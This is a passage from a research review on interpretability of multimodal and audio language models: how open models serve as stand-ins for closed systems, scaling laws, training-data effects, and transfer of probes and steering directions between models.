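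A harder test used pairs of descriptions ending in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and for a tree, and required both drawings to be right. Show-o2 succeeded on 8 of 30 pairs and HunyuanImage-3.0 on 6. SenseNova-U1 succeeded on 4 and BAGEL on 2, which could plausibly be chance. The two more successful models use one set of weights for text and images, while the other two use a second set for drawing. Sharing weights may keep the vectors in a form that works for both text and images, but four models and 30 pairs are weak evidence for that.

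These drawings show that a text vector contains "elephant" in a form the generator can read, but not that the model uses the same feature to recognise an elephant in a photograph.

A second experiment tested whether training a model through its image-generation route would change its written answers. The researchers gave Show-o2 short stories, such as one about white bread left in a toaster for three minutes, and adjusted its text layers until the vector for "bread" produced a picture of brown toast. They never trained it on the answers. Correct answers about the stories rose from 36% to 50%, while training on pictures of the wrong outcome left them at 35%. In HunyuanImage-3.0, pictures of the right outcome raised correct answers from 40% to 51%, but pictures of the wrong outcome raised them to 48%, so the content of the pictures explains little of that model's gain. The Show-o2 result varied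 widely between training runs, and these scores come from the stories used in training.

Braun and colleagues then took a second set of 56 stories and copied the trained vectors for each story's subject into the original Show-o2. Correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49, so Show-o2 seems to rely partly on the same vectors for drawing and answering.

Sharing is probably incomplete, though. *What Generation Knows* (2026) compares the vectors that six models use for reading with those they use for drawing, on 2,084 pairs of images that differ in one small respect, such as the number of objects. It reports that the drawing vectors capture fine detail better, and it proposes extra training to make that detail usable in answers, which wouldn't be needed if the models already shared everything.

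### Reading a picture before the model draws it

No one seems to have read a planned picture from an any-to-any model before it starts to draw. Braun and colleagues came close when they asked Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence. At layer 25, the vector for "the" in the copied sentence produced a bicycle in all three attempts, but none when the instruction named a rose. This is one example of a concept staying active during other work, and it does not show where a bicycle would go in a picture.

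*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tested whether text-only models that draw by writing code plan the layout first. Before the model wrote any code, a probe tried to predict which cells of a 6 by 6 grid the drawing would fill. It succeeded only for the part of the layout that seven other models also produced from the same prompt. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like evidence of planning. But the probe couldn't predict the part specific to the model, so it had probably picked up what the prompt implied.

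Janus-Pro and BAGEL would need a further control because their images depend partly on chance. The vectors for the prompt "a dog" are the same on every attempt, so researchers can't use them to predict whether the dog in a given image will face left or right. In Janus-Pro, researchers could stop generation after the top rows of codes and check whether the vectors predict the bottom rows better than the top rows alone do. In BAGEL, they could run a similar test partway through removing the noise.

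*Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) trains BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 to write object names and coordinates before drawing. People can read this plan, but it doesn't show whether the original models form one internally.

### Does learning to draw improve understanding?

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test, reported in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They started every model from the text model Qwen3-1.7B and fed it raw image patches, so no pretrained image encoder could hide the effect of training. "Native" in the title refers to this direct use of pixels. They trained some models only to understand images, some only to generate them, and some to do both.

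The table shows three ways of arranging the weights. The scores for "One job" come from two models, one trained only to read and the other only to draw.

| Arrangement | Training | Documents and charts | Visual detail and space | Drawing (GenEval2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set for everything | one job | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 |
| One set for everything | both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 |
| New set for all images | one job | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 |
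| New set for all images | both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 |
| New set for drawing only | both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 |

When the model used one set of weights for everything, learning to generate images slightly improved its understanding. When it used a new set of weights for all images, the same training lowered its score on documents and charts by almost five points. The last arrangement, which resembles BAGEL's, did well on all tasks, but it also had extra training in reconstructing partly hidden images. It wasn't compared with versions trained only to understand or only to generate images, so we can't tell from its scores how much learning to generate images helped.

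Learning to generate images can change a model's internals even when its answers hardly improve. Probes of the fully shared model showed that, after training on both tasks, its image vectors were better for classifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth, with the largest gains in the early and middle layers.

Wu and colleagues also found gains when the two tasks required the same knowledge. For example, training a model to draw geometric diagrams improved its geometry problem solving. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) also supports the view that learning to generate images improves understanding. Its method trains existing models to redraw an input image and produce its depth map and an outline of its parts. Specialist vision models supply the correct maps, so some of the benefit could come from the information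 in those maps.

On the other side, *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) covers more than 30 models and compares any-to-any models with the understanding-only models they were developed from. The any-to-any models generally did worse at understanding, though they improved on some kinds of task. Their developers had changed more than the types of output, so the results reflect the combined effect of all the changes. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites a finding called modal aphasia, in which a model learns to reproduce an image accurately but can't reliably recall its content in words.

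Producing images can improve understanding, but the benefit depends on which weights the two tasks share and whether they need the same knowledge.

### Does tone of voice reach the answer?

For sound, the question is whether a model that produces speech is more sensitive to how people speak. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sad speech. They trained probes to identify the style at each layer, then asked the models to describe the tone in writing. Random guessing would be correct about 14% of the time.

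Qwen2-Audio, which returns only text, kept more information about speaking style than Qwen2.5-Omni but used less of it in its answers. In Qwen2-Audio, probes identified the style 82% of the time late in the audio encoder and 79% at the last layer of the language model, but the written answers were right only 20% of the time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy fell from 85% to 74%, but the answers were right 54% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispers, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio.

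To see what drove the answers, Koduru and colleagues computed

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\hat t, x)}{I(\hat t, x) + I(\hat t, e)}$$

where $I$ is a normalised measure of how much one variable reveals about another, $\hat t$ is the tone the model reports, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the speaking style. A value near 1 means that the words decide the answer. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.27.

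The researchers credit the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech, but the two models also have different projectors and language models. A third model, Chroma-4B, also produces speech, but it named the right style only 23% of the time, with a leakage of 0.84. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven topics to make the comparison fairer, Chroma's leakage fell to 0.32, so its reliance on words depends on the measure. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, only one of them to produce speech.

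Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, found a different result for Qwen2.5-Omni. Their probes for a speaker's age, gender and emotion performed well in the first seven of its 28 language-model layers, but fell to near chance by the last layer. They used different recordings and labels from Koduru and colleagues, and whispering may stay detectable through more layers than emotion does.

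Both teams averaged the vectors at the audio positions, so their results don't show what reaches the position where the model writes its answer. Information about tone could fade from the audio positions after it has already reached the answer position. Swapping vectors between a cheerful and a furious recording of the same sentence (activation patching) could test this.

A model can retain information about a voice without producing speech. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* that a probe on Gemma 4 12B could explain 93% of the variation in pitch at layer 4, 46% at layer 24 and 24% at the last layer, 48. Information about individual speech sounds peaked at layer 11 and then faded more sharply than information about pitch. The recordings had no emotion labels, and the study didn't test whether Gemma uses pitch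 when it answers.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen2-Audio and other speech models performed close to chance at detecting stressed words, while a model based on the speech recogniser Whisper detected them reliably.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, identified 31% of angry recordings as angry from the sound alone, 5% from the words alone and 26% from both together. For fearful recordings, adding the words lowered the figure from 26% to 11%. Gemini evidently used the voice, but the words could outweigh it. Researchers can look for the cause of such a conflict in a model that outputs only text, because the behaviour they want to explain is a written answer.

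### Listening while speaking

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies PersonaPlex, which can listen and speak at the same time, as Moshi can. The logit lens shows that the model's middle layers predict the user's next words while the user is talking, even though the model is outputting silence. Once the model starts to speak, the same layers mostly predict its own output. A model that waits its turn and answers in text couldn't show this effect.

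They measured this focus on the user as the probability that the hidden vector $h^{(t)}$ gives to the user's next audio token:

$$S(t) = P\left(u^{(t+1)} \mid h^{(t)}\right)$$

When a user interrupted the model, $S$ stayed low for seven or eight steps, or about 0.6 seconds. When the model was not already speaking, $S$ rose almost at once.

To test whether the delay mattered, Chang and colleagues interrupted PersonaPlex with questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" It answered 28% correctly. They then computed a vector from the difference between its listening and speaking states and added it to the model's activations at the moment of interruption. Correct answers rose to 45%, and the share of replies that mentioned the first word rose from 40% to 72%. This is good evidence that the slow change of state causes some of the errors.

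*Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) uses Moshi's weights for a related experiment. It connects two copies of the model so that each receives the other's speech, which lets researchers compare the copies' activations as they take turns.

### Which questions need a model that generates

A text-output model is a reasonable choice for studying written answers, such as how a system names the dog in a photograph or whether an angry voice changes its reply. If the closed system may also generate images, researchers should use Show-o2 to replicate any finding about early or middle layers, because learning to generate images changed those layers most in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

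Researchers need a transformer that both understands and generates images to test whether the feature that recognises a dog also helps to draw one, or to study how a picture takes shape after the prompt. Show-o2 is suitable for studying this with diffusion, and Janus-Pro with discrete tokens. BAGEL is better for studying what information passes between understanding and generation, because its two sets of weights are connected only through attention. To study interruptions in spoken conversation, researchers need Moshi or PersonaPlex.

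Choosing a stand-in for studying how a closed system sets its tone of voice is harder, because the choice depends on whether a separate network produces the speech. If so, something like Qwen3-Omni's Talker is the better match, but there seem to be no studies of a Talker's internals. If one network does everything, Moshi is closer. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as a single network, which favours Moshi. Google's documents on Live Translate fit either design, so a result found in both Moshi and Qwen3-Omni would be a safer basis for conclusions about it than a result from only one of them.

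## Do scale and training data outweigh design?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Gemini 3 Pro reads charts and can study either a small model that learned text and images together or a much larger one that began as a text model. A researcher who picks the larger model assumes that ability matters more than design. Researchers who study the Qwen-VL models imply something like this, though they rarely defend it. The best support for this assumption comes from scaling studies, in which researchers train many models of different sizes and designs and compare their loss on data not used in training (lower is better).

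### Designs that reach the same loss

The 457 models that Shukor and colleagues trained, with and without image encoders, mostly had 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. The loss followed the same kind of formula as in text models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. For the encoder-free models, $\alpha$ was 0.301 and $\beta$ was 0.335. In both designs the loss fell in proportion to roughly $C^{-0.049}$, where $C$ is the computation used for training, so ten times the computation lowered it by about 11%. The main difference was that, for the same computation, encoder-free models did best with fewer parameters and more data than the other design.

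The advantage of starting from a pretrained text model also faded with more training. The team compared training from scratch with continuing from a one-billion-parameter text model already trained on over two trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on ordinary text and on documents with images.

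Chen and colleagues compared the same two input routes in their larger matched models. The losses on text were nearly equal. On multimodal data, the encoder-free models did worse at every size tested but improved faster, and the fitted curves cross at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Kimi K2.5's pretraining took roughly 1,600 times as many. The crossing point is an extrapolation and depends on the subject. Encoder-free models should catch up early on science questions and charts, and much later on captions and on reading text in pictures.

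If these trends hold, a closed system's ability is weak evidence of whether it has an encoder. A defender of the larger model could also argue that it makes little sense to reject a stand-in over a feature that affects performance so little.

### When images enter training

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, varied the timing instead. All their models, which had 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, used a pretrained image encoder. By "early fusion" they mean that images are present from the first step, and by "late fusion" that text comes first. (Shukor and colleagues use the same terms for models without and with an encoder.) Their law is

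$$L = L_0 + A\,D^{-\alpha} + \sigma B_0 N^{-\gamma}\rho(R)\,\Phi(T) + C N^{-\eta}$$

$D$ is the effective amount of data, in which each kind of token has its own weight. For predicting captions, a token of plain text was worth about 0.013 of a caption token. The third term describes the shift after images enter the training data. It grows with $R$, the share of image-caption tokens in the mixture from then on, and with $T$, the amount of training since. The sign $\sigma$ is positive for text and negative for captions, so the shift makes text predictions worse and caption predictions better. $C$ is a fitted constant.

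With a fixed amount of text and captions, $D$ is the same no matter when image training starts. A late start packs the captions into a shorter, denser phase, which raises $R$ and strengthens the shift. The advantage of a late start for captions falls roughly as the inverse square root of model size, because $\gamma$ is about 0.5, while the disadvantage for text doesn't shrink, because $\gamma$ there is practically zero.

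The team checked this at two sizes, with 56 billion tokens per run. Each step is about a million tokens.

| Model | Images enter | Captions in the mixture from then on | Caption loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | at the start | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million | after 24,000 steps | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 300 million | after 32,000 steps | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 |
| 1 billion | at the start | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 |
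| 1 billion | after 24,000 steps | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 1 billion | after 32,000 steps | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 |

The caption advantage of the latest start over the earliest fell from 0.159 to 0.095. The very large text penalty in those runs is misleading because their second phase contained no plain text, and Liew and colleagues exclude that case from their text law. The 24,000-step schedule is closer to what a developer would use. On that schedule, the caption advantage fell from 0.100 to 0.063, while the text penalty stayed at about 0.13.

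Lower caption loss didn't produce better answers about pictures either. On MME, a test of visual understanding, the billion-parameter model that started training on images latest scored 68.4%, against 70.6% for the one that had images throughout. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early fusion for larger models. Developers of large closed systems have the same incentive to use it, which makes joint pretraining somewhat more likely in those systems but doesn't establish it.

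*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, makes a stronger case for introducing images early. Its main timing experiment used a 2.3-billion-parameter model that both reads and generates images. Each run used a trillion tokens. The first 0 to 800 billion were text only, and the rest were half text and half image data. Nearly all the visual scores fell as the text-only phase got longer. But the amount of image data also fell, from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion, so this experiment can't show whether the scores fell because the model saw images later or because it saw fewer of them.

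A larger comparison was designed to fix that. Its models had 13.5 billion parameters and were trained on two trillion tokens. The late starter saw no images for the first 60% of training but received the same total amount of image data as the early starter. It is unclear how, since the image data, half of all tokens, would not fit into the last 40% of training. The early starter averaged 41.4 on visual understanding and the late starter 40.7, but the late starter led by 26.2 to 25.2 on charts and text in pictures. These gaps are small and each schedule was apparently run only once, so timing seems to matter much less than the first experiment suggests.

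### What a loss curve hides

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so none of these curves shows that a mechanism found in one design exists in the other.

Chen and colleagues also measured how quickly each token's vector moved away from its starting value as it passed through the models' layers. Text vectors behaved almost identically in the two designs. Image vectors changed much earlier in the encoder-free models, whose first layers were doing the encoder's work. Image tokens in those models also relied more heavily on a few of the available experts. The early change appeared at every scale the team examined, so the designs still differed internally as their losses grew closer.

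*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* has the most relevant evidence on training history. The study gave the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training to text models at five stages, from untrained to 800 billion tokens. Each model had a separate, randomly initialized MLP for image tokens. Models with a longer text-only phase had weaker activity in that MLP and gave less attention to image tokens, especially in the middle and later layers. They also had smaller embeddings for the tokens that mark the start and end of an image. The paper calls this pattern "vision laziness".

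The design and the amount of visual data were fixed here, so the result is good evidence that training order changes a model's internals. It is weaker evidence that the models that started visual training late used the image less, because weak activity can still carry the necessary information, and the team didn't test this by blocking or patching anything. The models also differed in total training, from 200 billion to a trillion tokens.

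The result complicates the case for choosing the larger adapted model. Long training on text helps make such a model capable, but it may also teach the model to guess from the question instead of using the image. A researcher studying why an adapted model reports a dog that isn't in the photograph could be studying a habit that a jointly pretrained system never acquired. Qwen3-VL's two trillion tokens of later training may have removed the habit, but nobody seems to have measured this.

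### How far behind the open models are

A stand-in must still be able to do the task under study. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested open and closed models on questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over four attempts, with standard errors.

| Model | Access | Questions with images | Text questions |
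|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 66.9 ± 6.4 | 83.3 ± 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 58.7 ± 6.5 | 84.0 ± 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 50.0 ± 7.0 | 70.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 36.0 ± 6.8 | 60.4 ± 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 48.3 ± 7.2 | 71.1 ± 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 48.8 ± 6.9 | 63.9 ± 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | 47.1 ± 6.5 | 63.9 ± 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | open | 40.7 ± 6.9 | 62.5 ± 4.2 |

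The benchmark doesn't show that open models are further behind on images than on text. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3.5-397B by 18.6 points on images and 12.2 on text, but only about 43 of the 235 questions included an image. If the errors are independent, the 6.4-point difference between these leads has a standard error of about 11.

The Qwen3.5 scores are evidence against the idea that a larger model makes a better stand-in. The largest of the three models has 11 times as many parameters as the smallest and did better on text, but it did no better on images. For questions like these, a researcher would gain little visual ability by moving from the 35B model to the 397B one.

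Qwen3.5-397B also scored about as well on images as GPT-5.2 and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is unfair to older closed systems, because students wrote the questions in October 2025 to be ones that the chatbots of the time would get wrong. Still, an open model may match a closed system of an earlier generation quite well, and closed products are sometimes still built on an older model.

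Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. The difference on its index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't test vision, and neither that estimate nor *Blind-Spots-Bench* covers Muse Spark Open, which came out in October.

An open model's lower average score matters less if the researcher studies only pictures that both systems handle correctly. The open model has some working mechanism for those pictures, and its design and training history are better guides than its average score to whether that mechanism resembles the closed system's. No study appears to have directly tested whether a large adapted model or a small jointly pretrained one better predicts how a closed system responds when part of a picture changes.

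### What hidden training data prevents

Two models with the same design can differ because of their data. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge of the mixtures behind frontier models as "largely absent or gatekept". Its 268 experiments varied the amounts of text, images and sound used to train mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Images interfered strongly with learning about sound, while sound had almost no effect on learning about text or images. Repeating data soon stopped helping, and five billion tokens of images or sound used five times were worth less than about 15 billion used once.

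Their law replaces the amount of data for one modality with an effective amount:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{unique}}\;\phi(r)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k v_k h_k\Big)$$

$D_{\text{unique}}$ counts each token once, $\phi(r)$ is the diminishing benefit of using the data $r$ times, $h_k$ is the share of another modality $k$ in the mixture, and $v_k$ measures how much that modality helps or hurts. If a developer disclosed only its total number of audio tokens, most of these terms would be unknown. So if an open model recognizes tone of voice poorly, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is its audio encoder or the quantity of pictures it trained on.

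When training data is hidden, researchers also can't make more basic checks, such as whether the test images were in the training set or whether two models were trained on the same images.

### Two models with documented training

Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss universities and a national computing centre, allows most of these checks. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The group built them by adding discrete tokens for images and sound to finished text models. They use the Emu3.5 image tokenizer and represent each second of sound with 40 tokens. The group lists every training dataset and has released the code and major intermediate checkpoints.

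Training on the new modalities began with images and recordings without accompanying text, and the models learned to predict tokens of every kind. In the next stage, images came with captions and recordings with transcripts, and the loss was computed only on text. The finished models can't output images or sound because the group removed that part of the output layer. If the right checkpoints are available, a researcher could follow a "dog" feature through these stages and then search the captions for examples that might have shaped it.

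Researchers could test Apertus 1.5, as well as Emu3.5, for the end-of-image gate, since both began as text models and read discrete image codes. The two models share a tokenizer, but sources disagree about how it was trained, which matters for interpreting a negative result. Xu and colleagues write that it was trained only to reconstruct pixels, whereas BAAI's report on Emu3.5 says that it also learned to reproduce SigLIP features.

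The 8B and 70B models differ in training data as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The 8B model trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens of visual data, including captions, and the 70B model on about half as many. Both trail specialised vision models on perception. They are more useful for studying how training data shapes a mechanism than as stand-ins for a system as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

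NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) documents a more conventional adapted model, with image and sound encoders attached to a 30-billion-parameter language model. NVIDIA gives the number of samples and tokens for each of seven supervised training stages and says which parts of the network it updated. For example, the language model stayed frozen while the audio encoder trained on 242 million samples. These details let a researcher rule out some explanations for a feature in the language model.

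NVIDIA released only about 6.9 million of Nemotron's training samples, while the seven training stages used 434 million, counting repeats. A caption's absence from the released samples is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't used in training. Models from the Qwen and Kimi families also wrote or corrected some of the training material, so agreement between Nemotron and Qwen3.5 is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

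### The cost of looking inside

The larger stand-in is also much harder to run, mainly because of the memory it needs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes and fit on one good consumer graphics card. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up about 1,630 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone requires 21 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, or three servers of eight. Only 42 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the computation per token is only about six times as much as for the 7B model. But different tokens use different experts, so all the experts have to be readily accessible.

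Storing each parameter in four bits would reduce the weights to about 410 gigabytes, which would require six such processors. It would also change the activations slightly, so the researcher would have to check that the mechanism is still present. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is convenient for testing how lower precision affects mechanisms in general, because NVIDIA released it in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

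| | 7B model | Muse Spark Open (816B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 14 GB | 1,632 GB |
| 80 GB processors for the weights | 1 | 21 |
| Operations per token | about 14 billion | about 84 billion |
| Memory to fine-tune every weight | about 112 GB | about 13,000 GB |

The last row assumes 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb that covers the weights, gradients and optimiser. The row matters because some tests of a mechanism involve training, as when Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B to stop depending on its end-of-image token. The same experiment on Muse Spark Open would need over 160 processors, though training only a small set of added weights would need far fewer.

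Saving a model's activations takes a lot of storage, even for small models. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream for one 1,024-token image takes about 270 megabytes. Saving it for 10,000 images, the number in the *Narrow Gate* attention experiment, would take 2.7 terabytes. Most researchers would save only a few positions or layers, which they could choose by studying a small model first.

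## Do findings and tools carry over between models?

Studying a small model first saves work only if the results also hold in the larger one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. If so, Gemini and a good open model would represent a dog, for example, in much the same way. Results would then be likely to carry over, and the choice of open model might matter little.

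### How much do models converge?

The main evidence compares vision models that never read text with language models that never see pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain the measurement and then test it on far more data. It starts with 1,024 photographs and their captions. For photograph $i$, the vision model's vectors pick out the $k$ most similar photographs, $N^{a}_k(i)$, and the language model's vectors pick out the $k$ most similar captions, $N^{b}_k(i)$. The score is the share that match:

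$$s_i = \frac{\lvert N^{a}_k(i)\cap N^{b}_k(i)\rvert}{k}$$

With $k=10$, stronger language models agreed more closely with the vision model DINOv2, which supported the hypothesis.

Koepke and colleagues found that the average score for DINOv2 and one language model fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for a dog simply because there are few other dogs. In a large one, the vision model can pick a dog in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same breed.

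*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly due to the collection's size, since ten neighbours out of millions is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. But size can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of same-modality models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow to 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text held steady. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently.

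Other studies complicate the picture without overturning it:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance. They found that models agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are.
- Koepke and colleagues report that the link with ability levels off for recent language models on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that it continues if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement across modalities stays well below agreement within one.
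- *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more supportive, reporting that vision and language models share distinctions of meaning that match human judgments.

For stand-ins, agreement within a modality matters more, because Gemini and Qwen3-VL both take in pictures and text. That agreement is higher, but it may have little to do with what the models learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using CKA, the similarity measure that Harwath and colleagues applied to Gemma 4 12B. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made them less alike. The similarity that remained was mostly in how the models processed their input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two models reach their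 answers in the same way.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

A more direct test is to take something that works inside one model and try it inside another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using 11 open models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested transfer from each model to every other, for a total of 110 pairs.

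Researchers transferred three tools between models. The refusal direction is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction scores candidate answers to a question. The sentiment probe separates positive reviews from negative ones.

Nobody can simply copy a direction across, because the two residual streams may differ in length and use unrelated coordinates. The team therefore ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's vectors to the target's, using ridge regression:

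$$W = (X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the source model's vector for one prompt, and the same row of $Y$ is the target model's vector for that prompt, both after subtracting the averages. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small.

A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how the map can fail. Suppose that whenever the source has $(a, b)$, the target has $(b, 2a)$. If the source's refusal direction is $(1, 2)$, the matching direction in the target is $(2, 2)$. A researcher who doesn't know this rule fits the map on two ordinary questions, with source vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ and target vectors $(0, 6)$ and $(0, -6)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the result is

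$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.8\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is zero because the source's second number never varied. The map turns the refusal direction, $(1, 2)$, into $(0, 1.8)$, which is 45 degrees off. The researcher then adds a harmful request at $(0, 3)$ and a harmless one at $(0, -3)$. The second row becomes $(0.9, 0)$, and the map now turns the refusal direction into $(1.8, 1.8)$. This points the right way, and rescaling corrects its length.

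Armstrong and colleagues call the quantity that changed here coverage. For a source tool $\delta$, it is

$$c=\frac{\lVert \delta S\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X$$

In the example, $c$ rises from 0.40 to 0.90. The team proved that if a linear rule connects the two models on the prompts involved, the expected error comes only from the part of the tool that the map's data don't cover.

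The table shows the carried tool's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own tool. The two correctness columns use ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A negative figure means that using the carried direction to choose answers was less accurate than letting the target answer without it. The sentiment column instead gives accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

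| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine areas | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same nine areas, plus prompts for the tool's own task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

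In one case, the team asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs in computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama answered normally when the map was based on ordinary questions, but refused after the team added harmful and harmless requests to the map's data.

Coverage tracked success fairly well. Refusal directions with $c$ of at least 0.95 reproduced 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 reproduced only 4%. The ARC result shows that coverage must extend to the format of the input. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map was fitted only on questions. Model size and family mattered much less. With suitable prompts, the refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama reproduced 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one, although the smallest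 source models did poorly on ARC.

The 102% is less surprising than it looks, because a map that accurately predicts the target's vectors for harmful and for harmless requests will also predict the difference between their averages, which is the target's refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that 16 prompts of each kind are enough to build the direction in the target itself, with 97% of the full effect. The 54% from ordinary questions is more interesting, because random directions recovered at most 1%.

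The study used only text prompts, so it doesn't show whether a tool for images or sound would carry over. It also didn't test sparse autoencoder features or circuits. Even a good map for images would leave much of the present question unanswered, because a map translates what a vector represents without showing the path the information took. If a "dog" direction from Chameleon worked in Gemma 4 12B, researchers would still need a knockout experiment to learn whether Gemma relies on its end-of-image token.

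A more basic obstacle for closed systems is that fitting $W$ requires $Y$. An outsider can compute $X$ from an open model, but only the developer has the activations that make up $Y$ for Gemini or GPT-6. An evaluator with read-only access to those activations could fit $W$ and use the sentiment probe, but couldn't test the refusal direction.

### Using words to change what a model sees

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran a transfer test with pictures. For each word $s$, they found the direction at a chosen layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word:

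$$v_s = J^{\top}u_s$$

Here $u_s$ is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and $J$ describes how, on average, a small change at the chosen layer affects the final layer. Computing $J$ requires the model's weights.

They then fitted a single rotation to map one model's word directions onto another's, using 1,446 words that didn't include the test objects. They subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text. They rotated the result and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph inside Qwen3-VL-2B, which then reported an elephant.

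The change was also local. In 92% of tests with two dog photographs side by side, adding the vector to one half made the model name the new object in that half and not the other. Qwen3-VL's own vector worked in 100% of tests, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words worked in 0%. On a plain grey image the vector worked only 26% of the time, so it was interacting with the picture as well as pushing the model to say a word.

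Much of this transfer may depend on little more than how words relate to one another. Vectors from GloVe, an older method based on which words occur together, changed the answer 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the directions from language models. Using only the language models' output vectors, without their layers, came within about six points of the full method. Almost any language model learns that dogs are more like wolves than like furniture, so models that relate words in similar ways may still recognise dogs differently.

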